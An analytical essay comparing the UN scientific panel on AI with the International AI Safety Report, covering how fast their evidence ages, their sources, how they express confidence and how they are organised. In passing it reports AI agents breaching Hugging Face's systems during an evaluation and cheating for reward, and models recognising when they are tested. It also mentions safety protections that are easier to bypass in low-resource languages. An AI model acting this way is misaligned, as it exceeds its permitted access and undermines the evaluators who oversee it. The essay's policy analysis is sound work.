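The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also includes a chart with more exact rates, based on measurements up to May 2026. Task length doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. The table shows how much task length would grow at this latest rate and at both ends of the panel's range.

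| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.6 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 6.1 times | 8 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 230 times | 510 times |
| 72 months | 1,200 times | 51,000 times | 260,000 times |

Suppose that when an assessment's evidence collection ends, the best AI agents can complete tasks that take a person one hour. At the latest rate of progress, they could complete six-hour tasks a year later. After three years, about as long as a biodiversity assessment takes, they could complete tasks of nearly six working weeks. After six years, roughly one climate assessment cycle, they could complete 25-year tasks.

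That last figure is too uncertain to treat as a forecast. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down for lack of data or energy, continue at recent rates, or speed up sharply if AI began to accelerate AI research. The one-year figure has better support. They reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That is more than a threefold increase, at least as fast as the slow end of the panel's range.

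The formula also covers only software tasks, which suit AI agents unusually well because a computer can often check whether the result works. METR's data do not show that nursing or diplomacy is changing at the same speed. A broader index by Epoch AI, a research group, combines roughly 40 tests. It rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with eight before, so the acceleration is not limited to METR's tasks. But index points cannot be used in the formula, and neither measure shows that AI becomes ten times as dangerous or useful when task length grows tenfold.

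Some findings in a report stay correct longer than others. The panel's finding that developers cannot take a model back once they have released it for download will probably hold indefinitely, but a statement about what the best models cannot yet do may be out of date within months. Authors could mark the findings that depend on the current state of the technology, so that readers know which ones to check first.

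### Annual editions, key updates and briefs

Evidence becomes outdated while authors finish a report and while readers wait for the next one. The AI assessments have kept the finishing stage short.

| Publication | Newest evidence | Published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, first full edition | 5 December 2024 | Late January 2025 | About eight weeks |
| Safety Report, second full edition | Late 2025, judging by its count of company safety frameworks | 3 February 2026 | Probably one to three months |
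| UN panel's preliminary report | 28 May 2026, for data on AI companies | 1 July 2026 | About five weeks |
| UN panel's first thematic brief | August 2026, when METR reported on the incident | 21 September 2026 | Three to seven weeks |

Even an eight-week gap between the evidence cutoff and publication can matter. OpenAI announced striking test results for its o3 model after the cutoff for the first full edition, and Bengio had to add a note about them. But at the latest rate of progress, the length of tasks that agents can complete grows by only about a third in two months.

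Evidence becomes much more outdated during the wait for the next edition. The figures in the UN panel's preliminary report will be a year old when its successor appears in May 2027, long enough for a sixfold increase. If the third edition of the Safety Report is not published until the Geneva summit in June 2027, the second will have been in use for 16 months, long enough for an elevenfold increase.

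Test scores can also become outdated quickly. In July the panel reported that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months, or about 28 points a year. If they keep rising at that rate, a minister who quotes 45% next spring could understate the top score by about 25 points.

The Safety Report's key updates are meant to shorten this wait. Between the full editions of January 2025 and February 2026, the team published one update on capabilities in October and another on safeguards and risk management in November. These cut the longest gap between publications from about a year to about nine months, but if they had been evenly spaced, they would have cut it to about four. Each update covers only its own subject, so readers have to work out which parts of the last full edition are still current.

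The UN panel can publish thematic briefs at any time, and its way of working suits short deadlines. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the members had divided into seven working groups and opened every group's drafts and meetings to the whole panel (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Because forty people can hardly edit a text together, at least one volunteer from each group joined an "agile" group that met weekly and took urgent editorial decisions. Any panel member could still object.

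Publishing faster has a drawback. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work. A brief on a single event encourages governments to act early, so it needs to be especially clear about what one event can show.

### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The UN panel's first brief is the best test so far of how quickly an international body can assess a new development. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates the agents' breach of Hugging Face's systems to July. METR reported on it in August, so it was public by then. The panel published its assessment on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after the breach. UNSCEAR took nearly three years to produce its full report on Fukushima, a far larger task.

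The UN labels a text an "advance unedited version" when its editors have not finished working on it. The panel accepted this so that the brief would reach world leaders at the General Assembly, and the timing gave it an immediate audience. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

The release of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, showed signs of haste. The web page gives the brief two slightly different titles, and a panel member makes the same point twice in nearly identical sentences in the press release.

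These slips are harmless, but it is unclear who checked the substance. Neither the press release nor the web page mentions outside reviewers, and the resolution does not require any. In June, Bengio had said the panel might set up a system for consulting outside experts. Some members may have informally asked colleagues for comments, but a reader cannot tell whether any independent computer security specialist saw the brief before governments did. The Safety Report's early drafts, by contrast, go to outside specialists.

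A body that wants to publish an assessment within weeks could still send a short text to three or four named reviewers for a few days, and correct mistakes openly afterwards. The panel has promised to post updated versions of the brief at the same address and keep the earlier ones listed, so readers could see what changed. So far the text of 21 September appears to be the only version.

The subject was also a surprise. In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments among the likely subjects for briefs, but its first brief covered none of these. According to the United Nations transcript of the July launch, Ressa said the members had had "a big discussion" about a brief on children. An incident that dominates the news will usually displace a planned paper, even one about harm that is already widespread. The panel could avoid this by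 fixing dates for a few planned briefs and treating briefs on sudden events as extra.

### How the brief was received

Xinhua led its story with the panel's warning that traditional safeguards were unravelling. Ahmed drew attention to the panel's donors four days after publication. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published the most detailed criticism, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, on 6 October. They objected to the panel's choice of incident, how it presented the incident, the solutions it discussed and the secrecy of its procedures.

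The critics' main complaint is that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated a company's failure as a mystery about the model. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the obvious response is to hold the company liable. The panel's documents only partly support this complaint. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and the brief attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment.

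The two explanations are also compatible. A company can be careless in testing a system that its training methods have made hard to control, and a court could hold it responsible for both. But the panel described the training problem as more serious, and the critics are right that this affects which remedies readers will think of.

The panel wrote that courts handling liability would face hard questions about causation, what counts as reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to pay. Tucker and colleagues wanted liability at the centre. The panel may not recommend it, but it could review the evidence on liability as fully as the evidence on technical controls.

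Their point about wording is stronger. The panel said it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour. But elsewhere it wrote that the agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward, which attributes a motive to them. An outside reviewer would probably have caught the inconsistency, so a few more days might have prevented this fault.

### Which sources count

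Official scientific reports have traditionally relied on peer-reviewed papers and data from governments, as Pouget and colleagues observe. That works less well for advanced AI, where researchers often publish important results outside journals to get them out quickly. Both AI assessments therefore accept several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness:

- Peer-reviewed papers have passed a check by other specialists, but the models they describe may be a year or more old by the time they appear. They are best for questions that outlast a single model. The UN panel, for instance, cites a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening from *The Lancet*.
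- Preprints are papers that researchers post before any journal has reviewed them. They appear months sooner, and the authors of an assessment have to do the checking themselves.
- Company reports describe things that outsiders often cannot observe, such as how customers use a model or what went wrong in a test. The company decides what to include.
- Confidential data can be the most up to date of all, but readers cannot check any claim that rests on them.

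The interim edition of the Safety Report acknowledged that some of its sources had not been peer reviewed. It said it used only high-quality sources, and it listed signs of quality, such as a clear account of the methods and a fair discussion of objections. This approach is sensible because peer review is only one way of finding mistakes. A preprint with public data and code can be easier to check than a journal article without them.

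The UN panel has not published a comparable test. Its reference list mixes articles from *Science* and *Nature* with preprints, news stories, a consultancy's survey and company blogs, all numbered alike. Readers have to look up the number at the back to find out what kind of evidence supports a sentence. The panel could label preprints and company sources in the text, which would take very little space.

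### Developers' own measurements

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel relies on developers' evidence. This objection applies to some claims, though not to METR's estimate of task length. Bengio and colleagues report, for instance, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody outside the companies could have repeated all those tests before release.

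It helps to consider what a company gains from a statement. An admission that a product might help someone build a weapon looks credible because it invites regulation. But it can also advertise how powerful the product is, and Tucker and colleagues accuse AI companies of using such incidents for hype. The admission may still be true, but an assessment should look for a second source and say when it has none.

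The panel drew on a better mix of sources than usual for the September brief, including disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's independent investigation and wider research. One company ran the evaluation and the other suffered the breach, so they had different reasons to exaggerate or understate what happened. Readers can therefore be more confident where the two accounts agree than they could be in either account alone.

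Excluding developers' measurements would leave large gaps, and independent testing would not solve every problem. Both assessments report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can mislead outside testers as easily as the developer's own staff. A more practical rule would be to state beside each important number who took the measurement, who paid for it and whether the developer could choose which results to release. The panel's chart of test scores shows only the "best published score", without identifying who measured it.

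### Passing on confidential data

Pouget and colleagues wanted the yearly report on advanced AI to draw on a wider range of sources than the interim Safety Report had, including data from companies. Companies will not simply hand confidential data to dozens of authors and government advisers. One proposal is for companies to give their records to a trusted intermediary that both sides accept. The intermediary would check and combine the records, then pass on a finding without the commercial secrets or dangerous details behind it.

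The government institutes that already test some models before release could take on this role, as could a private evaluator such as METR. The UN panel's preliminary report names two kinds of information for which an intermediary would be useful. The first is a model's internal activity, which researchers can examine to try to detect whether the model is being honest. For closed models, only organisations with deeper access can check such a method. The second is developers' records of how people use their systems. There is no common standard for analysing these records without compromising users' privacy.

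Incidents are probably the best place to start. The panel noted in the September brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. An intermediary could collect reports from many companies, remove the names and tell an assessment's writers how often each type of failure occurs. The panel cites aviation, which learned to manage risk through incident reporting. But aviation authorities can require reports, while an AI company could stop sending them whenever they became embarrassing.

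Any such scheme moves the problem of trust from the company to the intermediary, which may soften a finding to keep its access if it depends on the company's goodwill. Before accepting an intermediary's findings, an assessment should insist on published terms that state who selected the data, what the company could remove and whether it could delay publication. It should also mark every claim that rests on confidential evidence and avoid basing a major conclusion on such a claim alone. On those conditions the scheme is worth trying, because for many questions the alternative is to repeat what the company has chosen to publish.

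### Stating confidence and disagreement

The climate panel uses two fixed scales. Authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use set terms, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In July, Tucker and colleagues asked the UN panel to adopt this kind of calibrated language.

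The panel wrote in its preliminary report that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A reader who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 60% could both accept that sentence. A confidence rating would at least show whether the members were relying on a large body of research or on a plausible argument.

A panel cannot always put a number on a risk. In the September brief, the panel reported that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It also separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. Tucker and colleagues call this a "presumed neutral position" that still serves to justify concern. But a panel that has no sound estimate should say so rather than invent one. The panel could also have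 explained which assumptions divide the two groups and what evidence would change their minds. The Safety Report's scenarios for 2030 are another way to express uncertainty, since readers do not have to accept one number.

Careful wording in a brief can be lost before it reaches the public. The panel states in its press release that the brief does not predict severe loss of control. It also says there, "in simple terms", that the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling, and Xinhua put that sentence in its headline. Many more people will read the headline than the brief, so any confidence rating should also appear in the press release.

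Ressa told the General Assembly that the preliminary report would give governments "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who must agree move towards middle positions. Delegates can infer from this that some members are more worried than the text suggests, but not how many, what worries them or what evidence they have.

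## Running one assessment or several

The UN panel and the Safety Report have similar publication schedules and share Yoshua Bengio as a chair. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports that would differ much more than these do. A 2025 proposal from Oxford would have combined both functions in one UN body.

### Two reports with different strengths

Pouget and colleagues described an ideal assessment that would appear every year, cover every important issue, meet high scientific standards, use current data and win governments' acceptance. They thought no single organisation could deliver this because the aims conflict with one another.

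A report limited to advanced AI would frustrate governments that worry more about missing out on the economic benefits, a group said to include China and France as well as poorer countries. A broad report would take longer and give governments more to argue about, and Britain or the United States might complain that it drew attention away from the risks. Independent scientists can work quickly with new and unusual sources, but governments more readily accept findings they helped write.

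One proposal is to split the work between two reports. At the UN, scientists and governments would write a broad report together over several years, much as the climate panel does. The negotiation would be useful in itself, because the officials who took part would also be working on AI at home and in other international talks. A separate organisation would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control its text, and governments might only endorse the questions. The academics could then include forecasts and scenarios, which governments would probably fight over if they were drafting the report.

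Pouget and colleagues warned against a UN process run purely by scientists. They feared that it could "dilute the content on AI risks" and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. They also expected a broad mandate to spread the UN's resources thinly, and doubted that UN staff could match the British institute's technical knowledge.

They conceded that the climate panel's model might be too ambitious at a time when intergovernmental bodies were increasingly gridlocked. They also conceded that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable. The second point matters now because the Safety Report has no announced sponsor for its next edition. One of the 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped to write the report they wanted to continue, so the group was not entirely disinterested.

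### One UN body with several parts

Robert Trager, another of the 24, also worked on the Oxford proposal. By then diplomats were negotiating the UN resolution. A draft from March 2025 already called for a yearly report, an advisory committee of 40 people serving in a personal capacity, and a separate committee of 20 experts. Morse and colleagues wanted to replace the 40 individuals with 40 governments.

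| Part | Members | What it would do | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years | Approve the experts, any budget and the yearly report | Governments that support a report are more likely to use it |
| Expert committee | 15 to 20 scientists | Appoint the working groups and write the yearly report | Scientists without direct ties to industry or government make the text credible |
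| Four working groups | 15 to 20 specialists each | Report every six months, and on urgent topics when needed | The body can draw on many kinds of expertise without a huge committee |
| Industry and civil society councils | Companies of different sizes; campaign and community groups | Comment on drafts, and add a footnote if all their members agree | Companies know what the technology can do, and campaigners see whom it harms |

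The working groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on the economy and society, access to the technology, and its use for the UN's development goals. Each would have a vice-chair from an organisation that could preserve experience when volunteers left. For capabilities and risks, Morse and colleagues suggested the British institute, acting for the institute network. This would have connected the UN body to the Safety Report and allowed the group to time its papers for the AI summits.

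The voting rules were meant to keep the yearly report on time. Each passage of the experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council (27 of the 40 states) voted to change it. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but no single state could hold up a sentence, as one can in the climate panel. But approving the whole report would also take two-thirds, so 14 states could together withhold approval. Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen then.

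A more serious weakness is that 27 governments could overrule the scientists on a question of fact. Climate authors can resist wording that contradicts their chapters, but the Oxford proposal gives the AI scientists no equivalent power. Morse and colleagues point out that the UN bodies for civil aviation and nuclear energy already have councils of about this size. But the nuclear agency's board, for example, approves safety standards. Governments can reasonably have the last word on standards, but it is much less reasonable for them to vote on what the evidence shows.

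### What governments built instead

| Assessment | Who settles the text | Subject | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN report proposed in 2024 | Scientists and governments together | A wide range of AI risks, possibly with benefits | Every few years |
| Independent report proposed in 2024 | Independent academics | Risks of advanced AI | At least yearly |
| Single UN body proposed in 2025 | Experts, unless two-thirds of a council change it | Capabilities, risks, impacts, access and development | Yearly, with half-yearly papers |
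| UN panel | Its 40 members | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Yearly, with briefs |
| Safety Report | The chair | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | About yearly, with key updates |

The UN panel covers the broad subject of the UN report proposed in 2024, with the speed and independence of the other report proposed then. This is close to the arrangement that Pouget and colleagues warned against. Neither of the assessments now running produces a text that governments have agreed to.

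The first part of their warning, that such a panel would dilute the risks, has mostly not come true. The July report warned of catastrophic outcomes, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel then devoted its first brief to loss of control. Critics such as Tucker and Dignum complained that it gave catastrophic risk too much space.

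The UN panel's July report covers these risks in much less depth than the Safety Report, which has about eight pages on loss of control and seven on biological and chemical risks. The July report has one paragraph on loss of control, with a few mentions elsewhere, and a few sentences on biological and chemical misuse. But the panel's members wrote it in about six weeks, so it is weak evidence of what they can do in a full year.

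The second part of the warning, about legitimacy, looks better founded. Governments voted for the panel's members, but none has had to accept any of its findings. Oweke argues that such bodies rest on a "fragile equilibrium" between scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and lose authority when that balance fails. Leaving the text to scientists doesn't remove the politics. Salvaggio sees the panel's apparent attempt to define AI neutrally as political in itself.

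Still, the alternative that Pouget and colleagues preferred is less attractive than it was in 2024. Since then, the climate panel has repeatedly failed to agree on a schedule, and the United States has left the panel. A UN report written with governments over several years also could not have dealt with the Hugging Face incident within weeks.

The panel can also earn acceptance by choosing subjects that governments care about. In November it published a brief on capacity-building, which China and the Group of 77 had pressed for when the Assembly appointed the members. According to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on the website of the UN's innovation network, the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced models. Applications built for specific tasks already have documented benefits in health and farming. The panel also reported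 that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A finance minister deciding whether to fund a national AI model could use these findings more readily than another paper on loss of control.

### How much the two assessments overlap

At least three of the UN panel's 40 members have had a role in the Safety Report. This overlap is small, but it includes Bengio, who leads the report and co-chairs the panel. The other two are Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist, and Bernhard Schölkopf, a German machine learning specialist, who were among the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition. The total would be higher if any other panel member has advised on the report for a government.

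The 2026 Safety Report has sections on eight kinds of risk, and the UN panel discusses all eight in its July report. The panel also covers much that the Safety Report leaves out, including children's rights, surveillance, farming and the treatment of minority languages.

Bengio and colleagues had planned a slightly different division of labour when they narrowed their report. The panel took up three of the four subjects they had dropped: bias, privacy and the environment. It mentions the fourth only in passing, so copyright, which matters a great deal to writers, musicians and AI companies, is now almost absent from both assessments.

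The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Safety Report series eight times. Only three of the 386 references in its report are to the series, and two of those are to the same edition. But the panel relies on the 2026 edition for some of its main points, including the idea of the evidence dilemma, its concern that safety depends on developers' goodwill, and its judgement that existing rules and codes are fragmented. A government that finds these points in both reports should not count them as independent findings.

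Despite these borrowings, the panel doesn't explain how its work relates to the Safety Report. When describing what makes it unique, the panel calls other expert assessments valuable but limited by region, subject or lack of continuity, without naming any of them.

### What the two assessments report about loss of control

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote, based on evidence published before December 2025, that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. In July, the UN panel warned that the risk grows significantly as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that current oversight methods cannot manage it adequately.

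The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had strengthened its warning by September. Bengio said in the press release that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in a real system. The panel added that stopping the agents on that occasion did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents today.

The Safety Report and the panel's brief define loss of control differently. The Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The panel's brief defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The evidence had also changed, since the incident happened after the Safety Report came out. A minister who read these documents in order could easily think that the scientists had reversed their position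 within eight months.

The September definition is easier to meet. The summer incident does not meet the February definition because people stopped the agents. But agents that escape their instructions for several days could meet the September definition, even if somebody eventually shuts them down. The February finding may therefore still be correct under the definition it used. The press release gives the new definition without comparing it with the old one, although the same person chaired both groups.

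### What a second assessment is worth

A second assessment should let readers check the first, and it does so to some extent on jobs. Bengio and colleagues report no effect on overall employment so far, but signs of falling demand for young workers in some occupations exposed to AI. The UN panel reports similar evidence but attributes the difference between American and Danish results to institutions. A reader with both reports can see that the data are widely accepted and that the explanation is the panel's own.

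The two assessments are a weaker check on each other on loss of control, where they share a chair and the UN panel draws partly on the Safety Report. Having Bengio lead both makes it easier to pass on knowledge, and few scientists have his standing with governments. But if he is wrong on a question that specialists dispute, both reports may repeat the mistake and appear to confirm each other. Choosing a different chair for the next Safety Report would strengthen the check.

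A better reason to keep both the UN panel and the summit report is that if the UK government or the General Assembly ended one, the other could continue. This protection is limited, because the US government supports neither, and both would lose a chair if Bengio fell ill or resigned.

The main drawback of running two assessments is the demand on experts' time. Few people can judge research on the most advanced systems, and both assessments rely on them to read much the same literature, largely as volunteers. Some repetition is harmless, because the two have different readers and come out at different times. But five new pages on copyright or liability would be more useful to governments than a second general account of how fast AI is improving.

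Governments can also choose the report that suits them. A government that opposes regulation could quote the February sentence about current systems, and one that favours it could quote the September press release. This is a modest drawback, because they could do the same with two chapters of a single report. The drawback is larger when two assessments use the same words to mean different things.

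### Which coordination tools are in use

Pouget and colleagues listed several ways to connect two assessments without merging them. The most formal was a written agreement under which the UN would publicly request the independent report each year as an input to its own work. The agreement would also set out what each assessment covers. They also suggested giving each body a seat or observer status in the other, holding joint events and sharing advisers or staff.

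| Tool | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Written agreement | The UN panel's July report and the Safety Report's description of its process do not mention one |
| Observer seats | A UN nominee advises on the Safety Report; the UN panel has no equivalent seat for the Safety Report |
| Shared experts | At least three people, including the chair |
| Shared staff | The published lists of 21 and 14 secretariat members have no names in common |
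| Agreed calendar | None is apparent; each full report follows the date of a different meeting |

Most of the coordination that outsiders can see depends on individuals, especially Bengio. This coordination would weaken if he left either post, and readers cannot tell what information he passes between the two groups.

There are good reasons to keep the connection loose. Pouget and colleagues warned that if one report had to wait for the other, a delay at the UN would hold up both. Pressure to make the findings match could also compromise the independence of the outside authors. And if the UN relied too heavily on the independent report, governments that had no part in it might reject the UN's work as well. An independent report can also be influential without a formal link. Pouget and colleagues cite the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government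 commissioned and the UN later used. The Safety Report has had a similar but smaller influence on the UN panel, which cites it.

Sharing planned publication dates would carry little of this risk. If the next full reports come out in May and June 2027, governments may wait most of a year for another. The full reports are tied to the dates of their meetings, but the two teams could spread their briefs and key updates over the autumn and winter and choose different subjects.

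A written agreement would take more care, since Bengio would be on both sides. Ressa could sign for the UN panel, and whichever government or organisation sponsors the next edition could sign for the Safety Report. The two signatories would need to settle which team covers subjects such as copyright. They would also need to let each team comment on the other's drafts and publish what it likes.

The agreement could also require each full report to include a page listing where its findings differ from the other assessment's latest ones, and whether each difference comes from newer evidence, a different definition or a different judgement. A brief that revisits a subject the other team has covered should include the same information. In September, two sentences of this kind could have explained to ministers why the experts seemed more worried about losing control of AI than they had in February.
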